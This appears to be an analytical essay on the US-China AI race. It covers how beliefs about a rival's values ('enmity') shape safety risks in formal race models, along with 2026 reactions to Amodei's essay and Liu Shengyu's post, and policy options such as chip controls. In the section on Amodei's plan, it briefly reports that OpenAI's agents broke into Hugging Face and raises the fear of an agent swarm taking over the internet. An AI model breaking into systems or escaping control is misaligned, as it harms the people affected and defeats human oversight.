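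An analyst who initially saw only a 10% chance that the rival was sincere would move to 13% after the statement and 53% after the inspectors. Someone like Dulles might not move at all. If he believed that insincere states were just as likely as sincere ones to let inspectors in, perhaps because they had hidden the real laboratory, the ratio would be 1 to 1 and he would stay at 10%. His reasoning would follow the rules of probability, so any mistake would be in his guess about what insincere states do. People can argue about that guess by asking, for example, how easily a country could hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

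The formula is also easy to misuse in the other direction, by treating repeated statements as independent evidence. Ten speeches about safety by one foreign ministry follow one decision about what to say, so the last nine add very little. Counting all ten as independent would raise even odds to about 95%, which is more than the inspectors achieved.

A sacrifice meant to show good intentions can also fail to reassure a rival if nobody can check it. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans had merely hidden the programme. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned such weapons but provided for no inspections, and then greatly expanded its own secret programme. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reports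 that Soviet biologists said the possibility of America catching up had encouraged them to put performance ahead of safety. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

### The German atomic bomb

Germany's feared atomic bomb is the usual example of a race against an evil rival. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler realised that Germany might build a bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The American effort became the Manhattan Project, which eventually employed more than 100,000 people. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that uncertainty about German progress is partly why the United States put speed before safety. The physicist Edward Teller had urged delay to allow more calculations of the danger of igniting the atmosphere.

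Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. In 1942 its army concluded that one could not be ready in time to affect the war, and left the physicists with a modest research programme. The Allies did not know this until November 1944, when an American scientific mission captured German papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the Manhattan Project because its purpose had gone. Almost everyone else carried on, and in August 1945 the bombs killed well over 100,000 people in Japan, which had played no part in the original fear. Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

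The Americans judged Hitler's intentions correctly, putting German hostility close to 1 in Singer's terms, but German capability turned out to be close to 0. A country can therefore be right about how bad a rival is and still keep racing after the rival has dropped out. The decision to start the project was probably sound, because even a small chance of a Nazi bomb justified a great effort. The failure to reconsider after Strasbourg is harder to defend. By then the project had enough money, staff and momentum to continue without the fear that started it.

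After the war, some of Germany's nuclear scientists, including Werner Heisenberg, encouraged the idea that conscience had held them back from building an atomic bomb. Most historians doubt it. British intelligence had locked ten German scientists in a country house and secretly recorded their conversations, including their astonishment at the news of Hiroshima. Historians have had the transcripts since 1992 and still disagree about what Heisenberg wanted. An American analyst trying to work out what engineers at DeepSeek want has much less evidence.

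### Suspicion in September 2026

China and the United States were already arguing about AI when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation. China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that American firms also distilled Chinese models. It called the accusation further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

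Amodei's essay called for slower AI development and eventual cooperation with China, but also for chip restrictions that would widen America's lead. He warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". China's foreign ministry and the state-run newspaper Global Times both answered him within two days, the newspaper with its remark about a "Cold War playbook" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*).

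Some of the confusion came from careless reporting. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) presented the commerce ministry's remark about hegemony as a response to the essay, although the ministry apparently made it three days before the essay appeared. In *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Xinhua described Amodei's call to slow down but left out his call to restrict China. A foreigner who read only that report could easily conclude that Beijing objected to safety itself.

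Chinese experts mostly looked for a commercial motive behind Amodei's position. In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for civilisation turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation, but he added that people should take the long-term risks seriously. Xin Qiang of Fudan University objected more broadly, in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), that AI rules should not lock in the advantages some countries already have.

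This suspicion predated the essay. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes how Chinese commentators interpreted an earlier distillation accusation that Anthropic made during its dispute with the Pentagon. The technology site 36Kr called the accusation a lobbying document, timed so that Anthropic could use the Chinese threat to win a contract dispute. Many Americans at the time saw Anthropic as having risked its contracts for a principle.

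The commercial explanation is reasonable, but Amodei would have written much the same essay if he sincerely feared both runaway AI and the Chinese Communist Party, so the essay is poor evidence for either view. An offer to relax the chip controls in return for inspections would have been harder to explain commercially. Amodei made no such offer because he thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but to Beijing his refusal looks like proof that he wants to hold China back. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Castillo and Chan that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like while America was restricting China's access to computing power.

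Amodei did take a greater risk in one part of the essay, by committing Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's. He reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that this work had begun. A company with dangerous results to hide would be less likely to let evaluators in, so this is some evidence that Anthropic takes care. But Chinese officials most want to know what the American government would do with a decisive lead, and the evaluators cannot find that out by checking safety practices.

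### Liu Shengyu's post

On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on his personal WeChat blog about living alongside AI that surpasses people. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and he expects AI to match him within a year. Zhang reports that Liu thought society might end up either with communism, in which everyone lives better, or with something like the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, in which a few companies control most resources. Liu did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply. He wrote that control by Anthropic would be as serious as "letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies".

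Liu said he was putting it dramatically. Antipov (2026) points out in *Гитлер с атомной бомбой. В DeepSeek так описали монополию на ИИ*, a report on a Russian security site, that the comparison was about one party holding so much power, and that Liu did not accuse Anthropic of behaving like the Nazis. Zhang considers the comparison abhorrent but thinks Liu probably saw it as a fair reply to what Amodei says about China. The South Korean news site iNews24 reported that the post drew more than 100,000 views in two days. Liu then wrote a second post explaining that he had given a personal opinion and had not set out to write about Anthropic.

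He wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, other companies would go ahead anyway, which is the same reason Americans give for continuing their work. He also cast his side as the Allies, as American supporters of a race usually do.

The post is good evidence that at least one engineer at a leading Chinese laboratory deeply distrusts American developers, and that he could say so publicly without getting into obvious trouble. The reaction suggests that many others agree. Zhang found the comments overwhelmingly supportive, with some calling Anthropic "techno-fascist", and prominent Chinese outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered the post sympathetically. *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* (Lin, 2026) describes Chinese developers more generally as dismissing American alarm about AI as hypocrisy. Zhang finds this worrying because Chinese technologists know their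 American counterparts better than almost anyone else in China does, and until recently they thought the two groups shared the same hopes.

Liu's post is much weaker evidence of what Chinese developers at large believe. Thousands of engineers work on Chinese AI, and this post became famous because it mentioned Hitler. People who comment under a popular post mostly agree with it, and a Chinese engineer who admired Anthropic would have had good reason to keep quiet that week. According to Zhang, DeepSeek neither endorsed the post nor asked Liu to remove it, which could mean agreement, indifference or a wish to avoid attention. Liu's job is to optimise code, so his opinions are also a poor guide to what the company's founder or the Chinese government would do with a powerful system.

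Liu's distrust of Anthropic does not show that he has bad values either. He wants everyone to have advanced AI and says he joined DeepSeek, and has stayed, because it gives its models away. A nationalist or someone who cared about all of humanity might have written his post after reading that their country's success would be a grave danger to the world. An American who took the post as proof that Chinese developers are hostile would be reasoning about Liu much as Liu reasoned about Anthropic.

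The post also leaves out the monopoly that many Americans fear most, control of superintelligence by the Chinese Communist Party. Liu described the danger of a few companies owning the best AI, but he stopped describing communism after one sentence because he worried about the censors. Readers therefore cannot tell whether he would trust his own government with the power he would deny to Anthropic.

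## How beliefs about a rival's values change the risks taken in a race

Amodei has written that a Chinese lead in AI would put the world in grave danger, and Liu has written something similar about control by Anthropic. Whether or not they are right, such beliefs could make AI more dangerous, because a developer who fears a rival's success has more reason to skip tests to finish first. Researchers have studied this effect mostly with mathematical models. They usually express the belief as a number called enmity, which is how bad a rival's safe success would be as a fraction of how bad an AI disaster would be.

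### Why enmity makes teams less careful

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that harms everyone.

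The number μ determines how much a team's capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, while capabilities can differ by as much as μ. Dropping precautions therefore seldom changes who wins when μ is 10, but nearly always does when μ is 0.1.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds. At 0.4 it considers a rival's success 40% as bad as a disaster, and at 1 it considers the two equally bad.

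Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same safety, so each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *es*, so the team gains ε*es*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

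Each team keeps lowering its safety as long as the gain is larger than the cost. They stop when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that comes to more than 1.

With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster is zero. The two cases differ only in the teams' opinions of each other. The effect is weaker when more teams compete. With five teams, the same fall in enmity reduces the risk from 80% to 60%.

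Armstrong and his co-authors mention that enmity could exceed 1 if teams hated each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's win, but they don't analyse this case. The same calculation with an enmity of 1.5 gives two teams a 67% chance of disaster.

### Knowing who is ahead

Real developers know something about their own strength and can often guess at their rivals'. This usually makes the race more dangerous.

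If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can be only as safe as the runner-up allows. If the leader has safety *s* and an advantage of Δ, the runner-up can overtake it only by being less safe by slightly more than Δ, so winning would be worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The two are equal at *s* = Δ/*e*, which is the safest the leader can be without being overtaken. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe if enmity is 0.2, but its safety can be at most 0.4 if enmity is 0.5, and 0.2 if enmity is 1.

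If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the greatest risks. A weak team will seldom win, so making its own AI more dangerous costs it little, and doing so might let it overtake someone. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ = 1:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
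| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Better opinions of a rival lower the risk in every row, but least when teams hide their capabilities from each other. In that case the risk stays at about 33% even when enmity is almost zero, because weak teams still cut corners and stronger teams cut a few to stay ahead of them. This remaining risk depends on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model to let luck affect the result, and found that teams choose complete safety as enmity approaches zero. They also found that when small advantages nearly guarantee victory, a race can become extremely dangerous while enmity is still low.

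In the missile race of the 1950s, enmity was high and information was bad. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out long-range missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. An equally false report about British missiles would hardly have caused the same alarm, because Britain was an ally.

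### A worked choice

A simpler calculation shows what enmity does to one government's decision. The numbers here are illustrative. A government has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first if it shows restraint and an 80% chance if it races. Restraint carries a 10% risk of disaster, and racing carries a higher risk, *d*. In either case the risk is the same whoever wins. With the same payoffs as before,

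- restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 − 0.5*e*)
- racing is worth (1 − *d*) × (1 − 0.2*e*).

Setting these equal gives the highest risk of disaster at which racing still pays:

| Enmity | Highest disaster risk worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 1.5 | 68% |
| 2 | 100% |

A government that thinks fairly well of its rival will accept only three percentage points of extra risk to win, while one that considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster will accept 34. Two officials could therefore agree about chips, spies and the state of alignment research, and still disagree about whether to accept a 30% risk of catastrophe, because one puts enmity at 0.5 and the other at 1.

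The last row follows from the payoffs, though it looks absurd. If a rival's success is twice as bad as a disaster, an even chance of winning or losing is worth no more than a certain disaster. Restraint then has no value, and any race with some hope of a safe victory is better. Few people would say they believe this, but anyone who calls a rival's rule worse than extinction has an enmity above 1 and should expect conclusions like this.

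The acceptable risk also depends on how the rival responds. If the rival speeds up too, so that racing raises the chance of winning only to 60%, a government with an enmity of 1 should accept a risk of 25% instead of 44%.

niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, made a more elaborate comparison of this type for the United States. The blogger estimated how long each country would take to build transformative AI, how likely extinction was under each, and how good the world would be if either built an aligned system first. On this scale extinction was worth 0, and success by a multinational consortium was worth 1 on average. A computer then drew many random combinations from the ranges of these estimates. To niplav's surprise, racing came out better than not racing, although campaigning for an international project was better still if it had at least a 20% chance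 of succeeding. One of the inputs was the value of a world in which China built aligned AI first. The simulation handles uncertainty about that value sensibly, but it can't reduce it, and someone with a different opinion of the Chinese government could reach a different answer with the same program.

### A hostile rival that is close behind

In the models so far, all teams make one choice at the same moment. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a Centre for the Governance of AI paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, instead models states that can either use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. It finds that a state that is behind will usually wait if it is only moderately hostile to the leader or is too weak to have much chance of winning. If it is very hostile and fairly capable, it uses the technology before it understands it. In that situation, the danger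 to everyone falls if the state catches up, because it can then compete without taking such large risks, whereas more hostility never lowers the danger in the model.

They also find that safety research can partly defeat its own purpose. If states have been avoiding the most dangerous version of a technology, making that version somewhat safer may lead them to use it.

These results and the formula for the leader's safety, Δ/*e*, both imply that the runner-up's opinion of the leader is especially important. Armstrong and his co-authors gave every team the same enmity, but the *e* in the formula comes from the runner-up's decision about whether to overtake. If the two teams felt differently about each other, the runner-up's enmity, not the leader's own, would limit the leader's safety.

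If the United States is ahead of China in AI, as Bessent and most other observers believe, then how carefully Americans can work depends partly on what Chinese leaders expect from an American victory. American writers have discussed at length how bad a Chinese victory would be, but on this reasoning their fears matter less than Chinese fears unless China takes the lead. Liu's comparison of Anthropic to Hitler suggests a very high enmity, but he is one engineer, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how much enmity it feels. American officials who say that they must win in order to dominate China presumably increase that enmity.

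### Whether two hostile states could both pause

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a model of two states that can each race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% risk of building an unsafe superintelligence, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win later.

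A safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *W*, and an uncontrolled superintelligence is worth −*C*. *W*, the winner's advantage, ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects both military power and hostility between the states. *C* has no upper limit, because people may think extinction is far worse than victory is good.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and there is little doubt about what it takes to build superintelligence (0.1 on the paper's scale). Racing against a rival that has paused then raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the paper's formulas imply that neither state would break a mutual pause if *C* is at least about 1.6. If *W* is 0.7, a *C* of about 0.8 is enough. A state would pause while its rival raced only if *C* were much higher, about 8.9 when *W* is 1 and 5.9 when *W* is 0.7.

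Armstrong's enmity can be calculated from these two numbers as *W*/(1 + *C*), the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster. The thresholds for the two values of *W* then turn out to be the same:

| Enmity | What equally capable states would do |
|---|---|
| Above about 0.39 | Both race |
| Between about 0.10 and 0.39 | Both pause if each trusts the other to, otherwise both race |
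| Below about 0.10 | Both pause, whatever each expects of the other |

The middle row is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe. Enmity measures how bad a state thinks its rival's victory would be compared with a disaster, so a state can reach this row by thinking better of its rival or by fearing disaster more. Roussel and his co-authors hope for the second change. They argue that fear of losing control of AI has grown since 2023, when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. But their polling evidence is mostly about Americans, so it is a poor guide to how Chinese leaders weigh a disaster against an American victory.

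A mutual pause can fail when one state is far ahead. Suppose that, with *W* = 1 and *C* = 2, the leader wins 88% of the time when both states make the same choice. The leader would rather pause, even if its rival races. But racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and the laggard will accept a 15% risk of disaster for that gain. So the leader pauses and the laggard races, much as in the model by Stafford and his co-authors.

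*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that a pause can be stable however bad a rival's victory would be. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. A state that breaks the pause builds it alone, and either wins or causes doom. It has no reason to break the pause if the probability of doom is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is now how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. This threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include how bad losing is, because a state can't lose to a rival that isn't building superintelligence.

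The post's conclusion differs from that of Roussel and his co-authors because the two assume different kinds of pause. In their model, somebody still builds superintelligence eventually, so a state that pauses has to worry about who that will be. In the post, a pause lasts as long as both sides keep to it. Enmity could therefore matter much more under a treaty that only delayed superintelligence than under one that prevented it.

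Enmity also affects how much trust a permanent pause needs. The post's payoffs can be worked through with a 20% chance of doom, where doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to the rival would be neither good nor bad, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 29% chance that the other side will. That threshold rises to 44% if losing is as bad as winning is good, and to 80% if losing is as bad as doom.

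One commenter objected that the decision-makers may value winning far more than the post supposes. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely.

Root (2026) found less room for agreement at first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, his study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. New superweapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike worsen the outcome. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that both countries share, such as misaligned AI.

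### What people did in an experimental race

In these models, decision-makers calculate well and care only about their payoffs. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They paired volunteers online and told each one to act for a company in a technology race. The analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

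In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. If both chose safe development, they earned 1 unit each for the round, and if both chose unsafe development, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

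However, winners, unlike losers, risked losing everything. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Players chose unsafe development 56% of the time whether the maximum was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. The figure was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. A separate test of how willing people were to gamble also failed to predict their choices.

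The players in the 90% group gave up a lot of money. In a race of average length, two people who always played safe would have earned 59 units each, while two who always played unsafe could expect about 7. Some of their unsafe choices still made sense. A single unsafe round was enough to beat someone who always played safe, and it carried only about a 10% chance of a setback. Against someone who always played unsafe, playing unsafe too earned slightly more on average than playing safe.

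The opponent's last move better predicted people's choices. If the opponent had chosen unsafe development in the previous round, the odds that a player chose it were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. The researchers found this after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment needs to confirm it. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After both players had played safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just played unsafe themselves, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to do it again.

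The experiment didn't measure enmity, since the players were strangers with no reason to dislike each other. An accident in the game also harmed only the winner, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would harm everybody. Still, the experiment suggests that people can get into a dangerous race without thinking badly of their opponents. If governments behave similarly, evidence that a rival is cutting corners on safety may matter more than evidence about what it ultimately wants.

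### Dislike, fear and carelessness

Each of these models takes enmity as an input, either a single value or a range, so none of them can be used to work out how large a government's enmity should be. People disagree about the right value partly because they imagine different defeats. *China Derangement Syndrome* distinguishes several things that Americans may mean when they warn that China will win. China might take control of the American government. It might become richer and more admired, so that other countries copy its institutions. Or it might just make its own regime too strong for anyone to overthrow. An American could reasonably put enmity close to 1 for conquest and close to 0 for a loss of prestige, and it would be a serious mistake to use the value for conquest when a loss of prestige is the likely outcome.

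The enmity a person assigns also depends on how they value the future. Someone who cares mainly about average lives might give Delaney's comfortable but closed future under Chinese Communist Party rule an enmity of 0.2, while someone who compares it with the best future humanity could achieve might give it 0.95.

Even a precise number for enmity would combine two worries. Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out that enmity can be high because states are bitter rivals or because losing would do great harm to a state's security. Hostile states would hardly risk a catastrophe over a slightly better fighter jet, while friendly states might still be nervous if the winner could disarm the other overnight. Evidence that Chinese developers have benign values would reduce the worry about rivalry, but it might do little about the worry over losing.

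Competitors could reduce enmity without changing their values by promising to give up some of what they win. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to Armstrong's model for competing firms. Suppose that every firm pledges half its winnings to good causes, and considers money going to those causes only 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.9 then has the same effect on safety as an enmity of 0.5 would have without the pledge. However, the winner might become powerful enough to ignore its promise, and this would be harder to prevent between states than between firms.

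Commercial competition can produce a race even without hostility. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though each expects that reaching AGI will do the firm itself more harm than good. In the model, dividing the same total resources among more firms also shifts resources from safety to speed.

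A government may also race because it thinks its rival is careless. In the worked choice, the risk of disaster was the same whoever won. Suppose instead that the government's own project has a 10% risk and its rival's has a 40% risk, and that enmity is zero because the rival means well. With an even chance of winning, the overall risk of disaster is 25%. If racing raised the government's chance of winning to 80%, its own risk could rise to 21% before the overall risk exceeded 25%. The rival's good intentions would give it no reason to hold back. But if the race also pushed the rival's risk up to 60%, the government's own risk could rise only to 16%.

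Emery-Xu and his co-authors find a similar effect between different kinds of government. They assume that autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, and show that a democracy would then take less care against an autocracy than against another democracy. They base this assumption on research on military casualties, which finds that democracies tend to be more careful with lives. It may not hold for a disaster that would kill the autocrat too. A Chinese official could also make the opposite assumption, that America is the less careful country. Zhong's commentary in *Qiushi* blamed the break-in at Hugging Face on America's neglect of safety. Someone in Beijing who believed this could want China to win the race without wishing Americans any harm.

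## Which policies depend on trusting a rival's values

A government that fears a rival's AI could try to win the race, withhold chips, slow down together with its allies, threaten to wreck the rival's project, sign a treaty or build the technology jointly. These policies rely on different beliefs about the rival. Some turn out badly if the rival is better than the government thought, and others if it is worse. An official who is unsure what the Chinese or the Americans want can still compare how much harm each mistake would do.

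### Racing for dominance

Trump posted in September 2026 that whoever wins AI, wins, and Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. To act on this, an American official has to believe that a Chinese victory would be terrible, that an American victory would be good, that Americans would keep control of what they built, and that no bargain with Beijing could make the race unnecessary. A Chinese official who wanted to race would need the same beliefs with the countries reversed.

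Racing to build superintelligence can be a mistake even against a malevolent rival, as Katzke and Futerman argue. If the rival would have used superintelligence decently, racing added to the risk of disaster for very little benefit.

### Denying China chips

American companies design the most capable AI chips, and the US government limits which of them China can buy. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, said access to these chips and the tools for making them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party catch up. In November 2026 the best chip Chinese companies could buy with a licence was still the H200, from Nvidia's second tier.

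Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. That month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop them from getting around the limits this way. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China now needs a licence for its advanced chips. Most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need one too, because American officials fear that chips sent there will end up in China. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

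Chip controls require less confidence about Chinese intentions than racing does. Someone who thinks Chinese developers mean well but test too little could support the controls, and so could someone who thinks the Party wants to rule the world. American developers don't have to hurry for the controls to work. If the controls prove to be a mistake, Washington can lift them, perhaps in return for a concession.

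The mistake would still do harm, because Chinese hospitals and universities would have gone without computing power for no good reason. So would Brazilian ones, whatever anyone thinks of Brazil's intentions. Controls may also make a later agreement harder to check. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI through the computing power it needs. Inspectors could use the same idea, since the sales records of a few foreign suppliers would show roughly how many chips China has. But if controls lead China to make all its own chips, those records will be of little use. Bessent has said that Chinese companies are ordering few H200s while they try to develop their own chips, though he thinks they are many years behind.

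### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei combined chip controls with a proposal to slow AI development. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models became that capable could greatly reduce the danger.

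His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company gives outside evaluators the continuing access that Anthropic has already promised. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, because the law makes it difficult.
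3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

A company can admit evaluators without holding any opinion about China. Amodei's distrust of the Party matters most to coordination among democracies, because it determines how long they may slow down. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as wanting the slowdown to be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes. If the slowdown exceeds that lead, Amodei wrote, Chinese projects will pull ahead and run the alignment risks that American companies are preventing. Even if the Chinese projects avoid those risks, he expects they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He would protect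 the lead by refusing to sell China chips or chipmaking equipment, stopping unauthorised distillation and improving security at AI companies.

The best Chinese models are only some months behind, and a six-month lead allows a six-month slowdown, well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028 includes a lead of 12 to 24 months, but only after Washington has tightened its chip controls, so the controls would have to work before a slowdown could last long enough. Global coordination, meanwhile, needs the consent of Beijing, which the controls are meant to hold back. Beijing's angry response to the essay was discouraging, but it might still agree if it feared an AI disaster enough, or if it wanted the chips badly enough to accept inspectors.

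### The objection that slowing down helps China

Leavy thinks there are two ways to win at AI and that Amodei's plan threatens both. A country can reach superintelligence first, or it can supply the open models that everyone else builds on. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Leavy argues that pre-release tests, inspectors and an owner who can recall a model are incompatible with software that anyone may download and change. If American companies stopped making such software, developing countries would build on China's.

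Trump was blunter. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that he considered a "high IQ" president the only guardrail AI needs. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei, but their companies could not safely coordinate without help from a government whose president saw no need for other guardrails.

Amodei's limit partly answers Leavy's point about superintelligence, because American companies that give up no more than their lead should not fall behind. However, they would have to know how large the lead is, and a Chinese laboratory could hide its best model. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. The size of that effect depends on how much Chinese companies owe to distillation, espionage and published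 research, which American and Chinese officials dispute. Neither reply addresses Leavy's worry about open models. A country that cares about influence in Indonesia or Nigeria could lose some of it by following Amodei's plan.

### The objection that nobody has shown the danger

Other critics think Amodei is too suspicious of China. Shultz complains that Amodei implies without evidence that people in China don't care about alignment, while crediting American companies with "carefully preventing" problems that OpenAI had just admitted to having. The incidents at OpenAI support Shultz's criticism about American companies. He is also right about Chinese researchers, who publish a good deal on safety, but Chinese companies have rarely published safety results before launching a model.

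Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country can lead in mathematics, hacking, robots or the number of factories that use AI without leading in all of them. Bauschard would worry if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor repair, but not if it scored higher on a benchmark, perhaps for a month. He points out that military power requires minerals, factories, energy and trained people as well as capable models.

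Bauschard reasonably asks for a specific capability, which officials who warn about "losing" seldom provide. His point about factories helps his case less, because China already makes most of the world's commercial drones. If China lacked only good models, Amodei's example would be fairly plausible. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of forgetting, when he discusses China, that AI might not obey anyone. This is a little unfair, because Amodei mentions both China losing control of its AI and China succeeding.

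Like Katzke and Futerman, Bauschard warns that a large American lead could provoke an attack. He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if they thought American companies were close to AGI.

Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to such a coalition's closed membership. A biological weapon designed with AI would kill people whatever their government's politics, and a system that escaped control in Shenzhen would spread elsewhere. An agreement among democracies could lower the chance that one of their own companies causes a disaster, but it can't make the rest of the world safe.

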